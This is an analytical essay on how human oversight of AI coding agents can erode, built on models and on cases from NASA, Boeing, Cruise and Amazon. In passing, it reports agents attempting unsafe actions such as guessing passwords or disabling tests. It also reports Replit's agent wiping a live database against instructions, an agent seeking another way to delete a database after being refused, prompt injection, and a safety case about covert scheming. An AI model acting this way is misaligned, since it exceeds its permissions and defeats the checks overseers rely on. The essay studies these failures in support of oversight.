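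There is better evidence that models come to depend on the software around them. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) adapted a coding agent's tools and hooks (small programs that run at set points in its work) while the model was still learning. After training, the agent needed those tools and hooks to perform at its best. Popular products can also shape other companies' models. The *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) describes training a coding model on work done through existing products such as Claude Code, Cline and Roo Code. A model that learned to work without approval steps might therefore do worse when a company adds them, but this is an inference rather than a measured effect.

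Usage data could also reinforce a popular design, since a supplier with more users has more data to train on. *Echo* (2026) describes a code-completion model that learned from how developers at Tencent Cloud refined its suggestions. This method depends on people checking the output. Agents that run unattended would produce more records of finished tasks but fewer corrections. Whether usage data favours autonomy therefore depends on what the supplier trains the model to imitate.

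Approval records can reduce oversight more directly. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system of the same name that pauses to consult a person when it is uncertain. It pauses less at stages where the person has nearly always approved and more at stages where the person often overrules it. A tired reviewer who approves everything would therefore be consulted less often than an attentive one who sometimes overrules the system.

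Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, mostly score agents working alone. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that this steers development towards replacing people. Tests of human–AI teams are slower and more expensive because someone has to recruit and measure the humans. Once buyers compare agents by their solo scores, a supplier gains little from making its agent easier to supervise.

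In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual tests give complete instructions, so an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that would have asked. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task and let agents ask for them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had full information, but only 39% when it had to work out what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 86% to 5%.

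These results show a weakness that makes human checkpoints less useful, but they do not show that benchmarks caused it. Training can reduce this weakness. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with rewards for well-aimed questions, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work.

Agents that hand work to other agents could produce much stronger increasing returns. Suppose a job passes through agents at ten companies and each company takes 30 minutes to approve its part. The first company to drop its approval step shortens the job from 5 hours to 4½, while the last to do so cuts it from half an hour to almost nothing, which could win customers who need an immediate answer. Puffert describes a similar problem among farmers who control pests with predatory insects. Pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields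 often makes this method impossible, so each farmer has a reason to use whatever method the neighbours use.

This effect is plausible for agents, but there is little evidence of it so far. Stein describes the structural risks of many agents acting at once as mostly theoretical. In Stein's data, however, the share of new tool servers (programs that offer tools to agents) created with AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. AI assistance speeds up the growth of the tool supply, but these figures don't show whether people can still follow what agents do with the tools.

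### What a software update can fix

Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is much stronger for software, because software users can switch designs, whereas adopters in Arthur's model never do. Suppose 40 companies use the low-oversight design, nobody uses the other, and the value of each design now depends on its current number of users. Each company gets 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 9. A company that switches alone gets 8.1, so none does. But if all 40 switch together, each gets 12, so the move is worthwhile if switching costs each of them less than 3.

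A software supplier can switch most of its users to a new design by changing a default, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's permission prompts, whereas nobody could have switched all typists to a new keyboard overnight. When agents from several suppliers work together, a shared protocol could have a similar effect. A protocol that connects agents to tools can include requests for human approval as easily as omit them, because such a request can be a tool like any other.

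Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested one such tool in *Knowing When to Stop*. They gave eight models coding tasks with faults that the agent sometimes could not repair, such as a folder it had no permission to edit. Agents often kept trying long after they had enough evidence that only a person could help. Adding a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that used up all their allowed steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share of runs in which an agent tried something unsafe after it had that evidence, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

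Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' persistence to training that rewards finishing the task. If they are right, changing the interface will not always be enough. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the new tool and needed an external monitor that prompted it to review the remaining work. Also, 35.7% of the hand-off reports only partly described what the agent had done and tested. The person taking over would have to work out the rest, so the checkpoint takes more human effort than it seems to.

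Other work from 2025 and 2026 also made human checkpoints cheaper or more useful:

- Trinh and colleagues note that Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and that Codex and Cursor have interactive modes, although agents rarely use these features at the right time.
- Liu and colleagues compared seven levels of human involvement on ten research topics. Consulting a person at a few important decisions produced better papers than either full autonomy or approval at every stage.
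- Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, added a layer around an existing agent that lets it either act or ask, so a developer can add oversight without rebuilding the model. In their main test, a second language model played the human. The person can intervene only if the agent asks, so the layer is no protection against an agent that doesn't.
- *CentaurEval* (2025) is a coding benchmark that scores a person and an AI working together, which gives suppliers some reason to improve at it.

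Most of these are research prototypes. They show that developers can add checkpoints to current agents at modest cost, but not that companies will want them. Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy works only if someone can profit from the better design. If weak oversight mainly harms people outside the companies that buy and sell agents, no supplier earns much by fixing it. The low-oversight design could then become standard without lock-in, because companies would prefer it even if both designs were equally common.

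### What would count as lock-in

To show lock-in, a researcher would need to find companies that want more human checking and have the reviewers to do it, but keep a low-oversight design because other companies' choices make checking too expensive. That expense should grow as the design spreads and remain after suppliers have had a chance to change their defaults. Stein's data and the benchmark studies do not identify any such companies.

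A supplier could test for lock-in by making approval prompts the default again for a random group of customers. Many would probably switch them off, and their reasons would matter more than their number. If they did so because connected tools timed out or partners' agents would not wait for approval, that would be evidence of lock-in, especially if it happened most where unattended agents were already common. Customers who switched the prompts off because they found them annoying or trusted the AI would be choosing the design they preferred.

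## How accepted standards of oversight shift downward

People judge how much checking is enough partly by what they are used to. A customer who switches off approval prompts today may prefer to work without them, but might have thought this reckless two years earlier. If standards follow practice, oversight can fall a long way in steps that each seem acceptable, without anyone seeing a need to restore it.

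The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the *normalization of deviance* in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines the term as the process in which departures from a norm, such as a safety rule, become ingrained in an organisation.

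### What NASA came to accept

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against hot gas. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected the gas to touch the rings. When it did, both organizations increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

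| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, found that a ring still sealed at 0.095, and kept flying |
| January 1985 | Hot gas past primary rings, and the first heat damage to a backup ring | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
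| April 1985 | A primary ring that had eroded 0.171 inches and never sealed, and a backup ring that had eroded too | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, told the Commission that the launch constraint meant checking at each review whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". The standard was the worst damage the shuttle had already survived, so it loosened each time the shuttle survived something worse. Mulloy agreed when a commissioner suggested that the criteria for flight had risen to allow more damage as that experience grew.

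Paperwork could also remove the constraint from review. In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, an entry in the system marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error and said it had kept the problem from coming up as an open constraint in the final review.

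### Why each step looked justified

Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how engineers came to discount the warnings. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which convinced them that they had fixed the problem. Some incidents happened in such unusual conditions that a repeat seemed unlikely. Eventually damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the machine was working as predicted. Each safe return strengthened their belief that the problem did not threaten the flight.

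In Vaughan's account, nobody knowingly did wrong. Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, and the agency stopped flights for problems it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Staff followed the review and waiver procedures and took this as proof that they had done everything possible. Senior reviewers relied on the project's own engineers for their data, so the reviews confirmed the engineers' judgement instead of testing it. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's conclusion that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'". Vaughan found much the same pattern behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

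In the race models, the threat of retaliation can deter a company from cutting oversight because the company knows when it is doing so. That threat does little to deter people who believe they are keeping to the standard.

Vaughan's account fits some of the people involved better than others. In 1979, NASA engineers called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order". R. V. Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, thought the company should ship no more motors until it had solved the problem, but by his own account he did not tell "the right people". So the standard used in reviews and paperwork had fallen, but several of the people who knew the joint best had not accepted the lower standard. A confidential survey of those people might have revealed their disagreement.

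### Pressure towards the boundary

Normalization explains how a departure from a standard becomes the rule, but not why departures keep going in the same direction. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) offers an explanation. Rasmussen describes work as taking place within three boundaries, past which the business fails, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work becomes unsafe. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, which he compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, so on average the work drifts towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns work against this drift, but only while they last.

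Backup protections can hide the drift, because a lapse in one usually has no visible effect. Suppose a company's AI agent makes 100 serious errors a year, and automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer each independently catch 90% of them. On average, one error gets through every ten years. If the human starts skimming and catches only half, one gets through every two years. The company still has a 61% chance of a year in which no errors get through, compared with 90% before, so it could easily fail to notice the change.

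Rasmussen cites several disasters that fit this picture. Before the ferry accident at Zeebrugge, for example, people in different parts of a shipping company each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen blames "an aggressive, competitive environment" for such drift, but another of the examples, Chernobyl, was a Soviet state power plant. At NASA, the pressure came from the launch schedule and the need to secure funding from Congress every year. Before the Challenger accident, Boisjoly cited competition as a reason for more care, warning that Thiokol could lose its contract to a competitor if it did not solve the O-ring problem soon. Competition is therefore only one possible source of the pressure. All of Rasmussen's examples are accidents, so they can't show how many organisations drifted towards the boundary and stopped in time.

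### Inheriting a lower standard

Standards can also fall without anyone changing their mind. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly used the term *shifting baseline syndrome* to describe how each generation takes the state of nature it inherited as normal and measures losses only from there.

*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* found this kind of shift among fishers in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil. Among older fishers who used beach nets, 73% recognised that one shark species had been overfished, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. Fish that earlier generations had ignored or used as bait had become main targets.

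Something similar could happen at the software firm that He and colleagues studied. Developers who joined after human review declined there have seen only the lower level. Experienced reviewers remember the old standard and have the skill to meet it, so a company that lets them go loses both the memory and the skill.

### A model of a drifting norm

Suppose that in each round a company's staff tolerate a shortfall of 5% from the current norm for oversight, and that pressure leads them to use all of it. In the next round, they take what they did last time as the norm. If oversight starts at h₀, its level after t rounds is

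hₜ = h₀ × 0.95ᵗ.

Oversight falls to 77% of its starting level after five rounds, 60% after ten and 36% after 20. Nobody decided to reduce it that far, and in every round staff stayed within 5% of what they understood the standard to be.

The decline depends on steady pressure in one direction. If staff exceeded the norm by 5% as often as they fell 5% short of it, the level would hardly move. If they fell short in 15 rounds out of 20 and exceeded it in the other five, it would end at 59% of its starting value.

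This model also produces a ratchet. If the pressure stops after ten rounds, oversight stays at 60% indefinitely because staff meet the current norm exactly. The company may still have all its reviewers and skills, but nobody remembers a reason to exceed the norm.

If staff always measure the 5% shortfall from the original written standard, oversight never falls below 95% of that standard. Even a weak link to the written standard helps. Suppose the norm in each round is a weighted average, with 10% weight on the written standard and 90% on the previous round's oversight. Oversight then settles at about 66% of the written standard instead of falling towards zero. Once the pressure ends, the link also raises oversight again, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each round.

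The written standard has to stay fixed to stop the decline. If the company rewrites it every five rounds to match current practice, oversight still falls to 81% after 20 rounds, though that is far better than 36%. AI companies' published safety policies, which some revise every few months, are fixed only between revisions.

Staff turnover affects how fast the norm falls. If a fifth of the staff is replaced each round, and newcomers adopt current practice as their norm while existing staff keep their old standards, the average norm falls by 1% per round and is still at 82% of its starting level after 20 rounds.

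The same arithmetic applies to an industry of five companies that each take the group's average level of oversight as their norm. If one company always falls 5% short and the other four always meet the norm, the norm again falls by 1% per round. The other four end up with less oversight even though they never retaliated or tried to gain an advantage.

### How a clean record feeds the slide

An accident might interrupt the decline in oversight, but when accidents are rare, a company's oversight can fall a long way before one happens. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 0.5% per round at full oversight and doubles whenever oversight halves. A company that stays at full oversight has a 90% chance of getting through 20 rounds without a serious accident, compared with 84% for a company whose oversight falls to 36% of the full level over those rounds.

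Twenty rounds without an accident are therefore very weak evidence about which of the two companies is careful. Both have the same record, and the second may use it to justify its next small cut in oversight. If only an accident would make the second company stop cutting, it has a 50% chance of reaching round 40 without one, and by then its oversight will have fallen to 13% of the original level.

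Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to make the boundary of safe work visible, so that people do not have to infer it from the absence of accidents, and to let them practise working near it. Planted errors could do this for AI review. Widening the safety margin is less reliable, because people tend to adapt and use up the extra room.

### The same pattern in AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay. In a passage quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), he argues that companies treat the output of AI models as reliable when it is not, especially when an attacker is involved. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. Usually nothing goes wrong, and over time companies become less careful or skip human oversight because "it worked last time".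 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, wonders whether anyone will care until such an attack causes enough economic harm to make headlines.

Past success is in one respect even weaker evidence of safety for AI agents than it was for NASA's shuttle, because attackers choose their targets. A product's record from before attackers took an interest in it is little guide to what happens afterwards. However, companies can pay people to attack their agents thousands of times, while NASA had only 24 shuttle flights to learn from before Challenger's last.

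*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how standards of oversight could decline inside an AI developer. It reviews Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. One risk the paper identifies does not require the model to have such goals. Teams begin by giving the model low-risk jobs such as writing tests and documentation. As it builds a record of good work, they give it more autonomy and check it less, until it writes most of the new software and people no longer understand the system well enough to notice when something is wrong.

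The reviewers call this "highly plausible" if there are no strong safeguards. However, they developed the scenario themselves from experience in other industries. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and did not observe its teams.

They also found that Google DeepMind had expected its argument to hold for the AI model's immediate successors within four months, but had not tied that limit to anything measurable. They recommend stating in advance which model versions, uses and capability levels the argument covers, and what would trigger a new assessment. This would work like the fixed written standard in the race model. A team could still extend the AI's autonomy, but it would have to notice that it was going beyond what the evidence covered.

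The available figures are better evidence of changes in practice than of changes in standards. He and colleagues measured how much human review fell, but not whether developers at the firm now consider the lower level adequate. StrongDM has a written rule that people must not review its code, but the rule looks like a deliberate choice rather than the result of gradual drift.

The Brazilian study suggests a way to measure standards directly. Researchers could show the same set of AI-written changes to developers who joined a company in different years, and ask how much review each change needs. If newer developers asked for less review, the baseline might have shifted. But they might also know more about recent AI, so the researchers should first tell everyone how often the AI makes mistakes.

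### When relaxing a rule is sound learning

Success is evidence of safety, and a company that never relaxed a rule would waste effort on risks that had disappeared. NASA had a reasonable basis for relaxing some of its standards. The limit on erosion rose from 0.095 to 0.125 inches after new hot-gas tests showed that a ring could still seal with that much damage. Raising a limit because of such tests is different from raising it because the last flight returned safely.

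On the April 1985 flight, a ring eroded almost twice as far as the calculated maximum, which assumed that the ring would seal. NASA blamed a weakness in its leak test, made the test stricter and kept flying. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that the result should also have cast doubt on the similar calculation for the joints between the booster's main segments. The flight counted as a success because the backup ring held, but the erosion was evidence that the engineers did not understand the seal.

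Challenger launched with a joint temperature of 31°F. The night before, NASA's managers had also left out part of the record, comparing the temperatures of only those flights that had suffered O-ring damage, and they saw no pattern. With the undamaged flights included, damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

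Even a complete record may be too short to justify less oversight. Twenty-four flights without a disaster are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per flight. The record needs to be longer when a failure would cost more. Suppose a company spends $20 to review each change to its code, and a serious error that gets through costs $10,000. Review is then worth its cost only if more than one change in 500 contains such an error. About 1,500 changes in a row without one would show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is lower. If the error would cost $10 million, the company would need about 1.5 million clean changes. A record that justifies dropping review for routine work can therefore be nearly worthless as evidence about rare disasters.

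The record also has to describe the system that will run without review. A company that switches to a new model or gives its agent new tools has to restart much of the count. If reviewers were correcting the AI's work, a lack of accidents shows only that the AI and the reviewers were safe together. To learn how safe the AI is alone, the company has to count the errors the reviewers caught.

Claude Code users approved nearly all of its permission prompts. This looks like normalized deviance, since the rule remained in place after much of the checking had stopped. Replacing the prompts with an automated check looks more like learning, because Anthropic had tested the check against people and found that it stopped far more of the dangerous commands than they did.

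## Accidents and the return of oversight

A company that has gone years without an accident can easily trim its checks a little further. An accident usually reverses this, at least for a while. Managers who used to see review as a delay now ask why nobody caught the mistake, and they add approvals, inspections and staff. As the memory of the accident fades, the trimming can start again. Whether oversight falls in the long run depends on how much of it each accident restores and how long the restored checks last.

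### A model of the accident cycle

Suppose, purely for illustration, that oversight (h) starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.05 each round, and that the chance of an accident in each round is 0.2 × (1 − h). That chance is 2% in the first round and rises by one percentage point each round. The probability of no accident so far is the product 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 and so on, which is 51% after ten rounds and 45% after 11. The median first accident therefore comes in round 11, when oversight has fallen to 0.40.

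If the company then restores oversight to 0.9 and the erosion starts again, the cycle repeats. Each cycle lasts 11.4 rounds on average, and oversight averages 0.56. This is not a ratchet, because each accident undoes the whole decline. But a company that kept oversight at 0.9 would have an accident every 50 rounds on average, less than a quarter as often.

Now suppose the company restores only half of what it has lost since its last peak. If every accident comes at its median time, oversight goes down a staircase:

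| Accident | Round | Oversight when it happens | Oversight after restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Second | 18 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Third | 24 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Fourth | 29 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

After every accident, managers restore half of the oversight lost since the most recent peak, so each peak is lower than the last. If they instead restored half of the gap to the original level of 0.9, oversight would settle into a cycle between about 0.60 and 0.30. A fixed standard stops the decline here for the same reason that it stops a norm from drifting.

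A company can learn from an accident and restore oversight only if it survives. If one accident in 20 is fatal to the company, a company that fully restores oversight after each accident it survives lasts 228 rounds on average, compared with 1,000 for a company that keeps oversight at 0.9.

### NASA between two accidents

After losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA stopped flying for 32 months and redesigned the booster joint that had failed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes how NASA also moved control of the shuttle programme to its headquarters and set up a safety office there, but did not give the office the direct authority over safety work that the Challenger investigators had recommended. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without a major accident. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth because a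 piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch, and all seven crew members died.

The Board concluded that management decisions had undone the post-Challenger changes over time. By 2003, schedule pressure, weak concern about unexpected damage and a "silent safety program" had all returned. The shuttle budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and the programme's workforce had shrunk from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. NASA had cut safety staff because it assumed contractors would take on more of the responsibility, but it had also cut the people who supervised the contractors. One person held at least three safety jobs.

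One reform after Challenger backfired. NASA began to label problems within its past experience "in-family" so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, but foam strikes counted as in-family and so got less. When a large piece of foam hit part of a booster in October 2002, managers set a deadline for corrective action, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. The Board also thought that the many changes since Challenger had strengthened NASA's belief that the shuttle was safe.

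The number of inspections is the closest thing to a measurement of the oversight level h. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reports that the Marshall Space Flight Center cut its government inspection points from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002, and that Kennedy Space Center cut its own by more than 80%. Nearly everyone the Board interviewed at Kennedy considered the inspection process inadequate and hard to expand, even slightly. Two years before Columbia's last launch, staff there had asked for an additional final review of the main engines, but management had repeatedly refused because it lacked the people.

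That refusal is good evidence of a ratchet in review capacity, because people at Kennedy wanted more checking and the earlier staff cuts stood in the way. It is weaker evidence that fewer inspections caused harm, since the Board considered these deficiencies unrelated to the accident. The Board also found that some of the remaining inspections were redundant, so NASA may have been right to drop some of the others.

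NASA doesn't fit the idea of a competitive ratchet well, either. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traces the pressure on NASA partly to the end of the Cold War. Without a Soviet rival, NASA could no longer win budget increases, and it tried to carry out the same ambitious programme with less money. Losing a competitor added to the pressure on safety. Oversight therefore does not necessarily recover by itself once a race is over.

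Some changes made after Challenger lasted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called it inaccurate to say that NASA ran the shuttle in 2003 just as it had before Challenger, and the redesigned joint played no part in the Columbia accident. A redesigned joint works even if people forget why it was changed, but attention is harder to preserve. The Board expected the energy that followed Columbia to "inevitably dissipate over time" as well, so it asked for changes in NASA's organisation rather than relying on renewed vigilance.

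### Drug companies that learn and forget

Two accidents at one agency could be a coincidence. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, tested the pattern across the pharmaceutical industry. They examined 146 companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Serious errors included those that forced a company to withdraw a drug for safety reasons or add a prominent new warning to its label.

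After such an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. Haunschild and colleagues interpret this as a shift of attention from innovation to safety. The extra caution declined over time, which they link to staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, pressure from investors and complacency after a long period without errors. Polidoro told the university that no data point in the sample showed a company focusing strongly on both innovation and safety at once.

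The study supports the repeating cycle better than the staircase, since companies shift back towards safety after an error. However, eight years is a short time to observe several full cycles at the same company, so a slow downward trend could easily go unnoticed. Patents and trials also show what a company was working on, which is only loosely related to how carefully it checked its drugs. Some of the fading may have been sensible, because a company that has found and fixed the cause of an error does not need to keep testing at the emergency rate.

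How soon a company reacts to an accident may matter too. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* finds that the delay before an organisation responds to one error affects how well it learns in later cycles. This result comes from a model, and nobody has yet shown it for AI companies.

### Aircraft certification after the 737 MAX

Restored checks might last longer if a regulator imposes them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers do part of its certification work. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the employees who approved much of its aircraft design on the agency's behalf. In 2011, Boeing launched the 737 MAX in response to a new fuel-efficient model from its rival Airbus. On 5 October 2018, a new law pushed the FAA to delegate more fully.

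A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia 24 days later, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Oversight then came back in several steps:

- On 13 March 2019, the FAA grounded the aircraft, and did not let it return to service until November 2020.
- In November 2019, the FAA took over from Boeing the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX.
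- In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people whom manufacturers appoint to do certification work. It also barred the agency from delegating certain safety findings about new critical features until it had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react.

These measures did not prevent the next failure. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The FAA had resumed issuing the final certificates itself, including the one for that aircraft, but this did not let it see each step in the factory. It responded by capping 737 MAX production at 38 a month and sending more inspectors to watch the work.

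In September 2025, almost six years after taking over the certificates, the FAA let Boeing issue some of them again, with the two taking alternate weeks. In October it raised the production cap to 42. These changes could be the start of another decline in oversight or a sensible reallocation, since the FAA argued that sharing the certificates would free inspectors to spend more time on the production line. The restrictions in the 2020 law remain. Boeing needed the regulator's consent to resume even half of one task, whereas a company that had added those checks voluntarily could have dropped them whenever it chose.

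### Robotaxis and coding agents

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi, operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped all its driverless operations nationwide.

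During 2024, Cruise returned to the roads in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with a safety driver in each car. In December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, before Cruise had decided whether it could do without the drivers again. The pedestrian survived the accident, but in the model it corresponds to the one that ends the series. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept running cars without drivers and expanded.

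The response was quite different in July 2025, when a coding agent made by the company Replit wiped a live database. The software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent and had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically, make it easier to restore lost data, and add a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without touching the code. Only the last gives people more opportunity to check the agent's work. The accident made the product safer in one respect but did not slow the move towards agents that run unattended. In September, Replit released a new agent that it advertised as able to work on its own for up to 200 minutes.

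Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, meaning those that customers use, after an outage at its cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes a 13-hour outage that began after engineers let the company's coding tool, Kiro, make changes on its own. The tool reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to review its changes. Amazon added the review requirement even though it blamed the engineers' misconfigured access controls rather than the AI.

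The better-known story, from March 2026, is less clear. Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. According to Fortune (2026), senior vice president Dave Treadwell reportedly wrote in an email that more senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said only one incident involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and none involved AI-written code.

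*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) sets out the conflicting evidence. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and the second did not. Treadwell had also written that best practices for using generative AI were not yet fully established, and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. The company had laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October and 16,000 in January. If Amazon did want more senior engineers to review changes, a smaller workforce would have to find the time.

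The March incidents are therefore not a confirmed case of a company restoring human sign-off. The peer review at AWS is one, because Amazon announced it, though it is unclear how strictly the company has applied it since. Amazon's broader direction is clearer. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo published in October, tells engineers that AI will be at the centre of their work and that those who do not learn to use it risk "being left behind". The memo recommends judging teams by long-term outcomes, but acknowledges that these can appear late and be hard to measure. A team that skimps on review could therefore look productive for a long time.

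### Why some accidents bring back more oversight than others

An accident can restore oversight only if someone notices it. If half of all accidents in the model go unnoticed and oversight keeps falling after them, the median round of the first noticed accident moves from 11 to 15, and oversight has dropped to 0.20 by then. Mistakes by AI agents are often invisible to outsiders, and sometimes to the company itself, unlike a grounded airliner or a lost shuttle.

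A company can partly make up for this by taking small incidents seriously. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the December outage, but it has a standing process for reviewing incidents whether or not they affect customers. It describes the new peer review as a lesson from the outage. Press coverage can also help, but it gives a company a reason to dispute the cause.

The remedy depends on the account of the cause. If AI-assisted changes brought down Amazon's website, the obvious response is to have people review such changes. If an outdated wiki did, it makes more sense to correct the guidance, as Amazon says it did. Both accounts can be honest, since most accidents have several causes. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that inquiries often stop at a technical flaw and an individual's mistake. The organisation then repairs the part, retrains or replaces the person,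 and believes it has solved the problem.

One company can also get so much of the blame that others see nothing to learn. After Cruise's accident, California's complaint concerned Cruise's cars and its conduct towards the regulator, so Waymo could keep operating. That may well have been the right outcome if Waymo's cars were safer. But companies generally gain a lot by learning from each other's accidents. Suppose five companies follow the same path in the model and all raise oversight back to 0.9 whenever any of them has an accident. The median first accident then comes in round 4, with oversight still at 0.75. Average oversight rises from 0.56 to 0.77, and each company has an accident about every 21 rounds instead of every 11.

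If only the company that had the accident tightens its checks, it pays for them while its rivals move faster, so it will probably start cutting them again sooner than if its rivals had tightened theirs too. A regulator can tighten the rules for everyone, but it often acts only against the company at fault, as the FAA did when it capped Boeing's production.

The final choice is between more human review and more automation. Eric Brandwine, a vice president in Amazon's security division, argued for automation in June 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes him as saying that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He prefers fixed limits on what an agent may do, permissions that fit the task, and holding whoever deploys an agent responsible for the result.

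This is consistent with how the fixes in this section have fared. NASA's new booster joint outlasted the agency's new safety culture, and Replit's separation of test and live databases does not depend on anyone staying alert. But a fix of this kind mainly prevents a repeat of the accident that prompted it, and the new joint did nothing to prevent damage from foam. The Next Web also reports Brandwine's experience that an agent trying to delete a database looks for another way when told it lacks permission. A human reviewer who is still paying attention might catch a danger that no one has written a rule for.

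Amazon's two positions are therefore less contradictory than they look. A colleague who reviews access to production systems exercises judgement where a mistake would be damaging, and these reviews can be rare enough for people to take seriously. If a company instead responds to an accident by requiring approval for every command an agent runs, people will probably click through the requests as inattentively as they did with Claude Code's permission prompts.

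## Cases in which companies reversed automation

Companies also return some automated work or checking to people when there has been no accident, because customers complain, savings fail to appear or a union objects. If such a *reversal* is quick, complete and cheap, the original cut had little ratchet effect. The best-known cases differ mainly in how much the company had dismantled before the reversal.

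### Reversals before the staff had gone

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its union that it would cut 90 jobs. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, 45 of them were on its customer inquiries line, where the bank wanted an AI voice bot to take over. The bank claimed that the bot was reducing the number of calls, but staff said calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

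The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. By 21 August, the bank had conceded that workloads had increased and that it still needed the 45 jobs, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). It apologised and let the staff choose whether to stay. The episode took a few weeks, and the bank did not have to recruit or train anyone. Its employees were still answering the calls, so they could contradict its figures, whereas a company that has already emptied its call centre has no employees who can do this.

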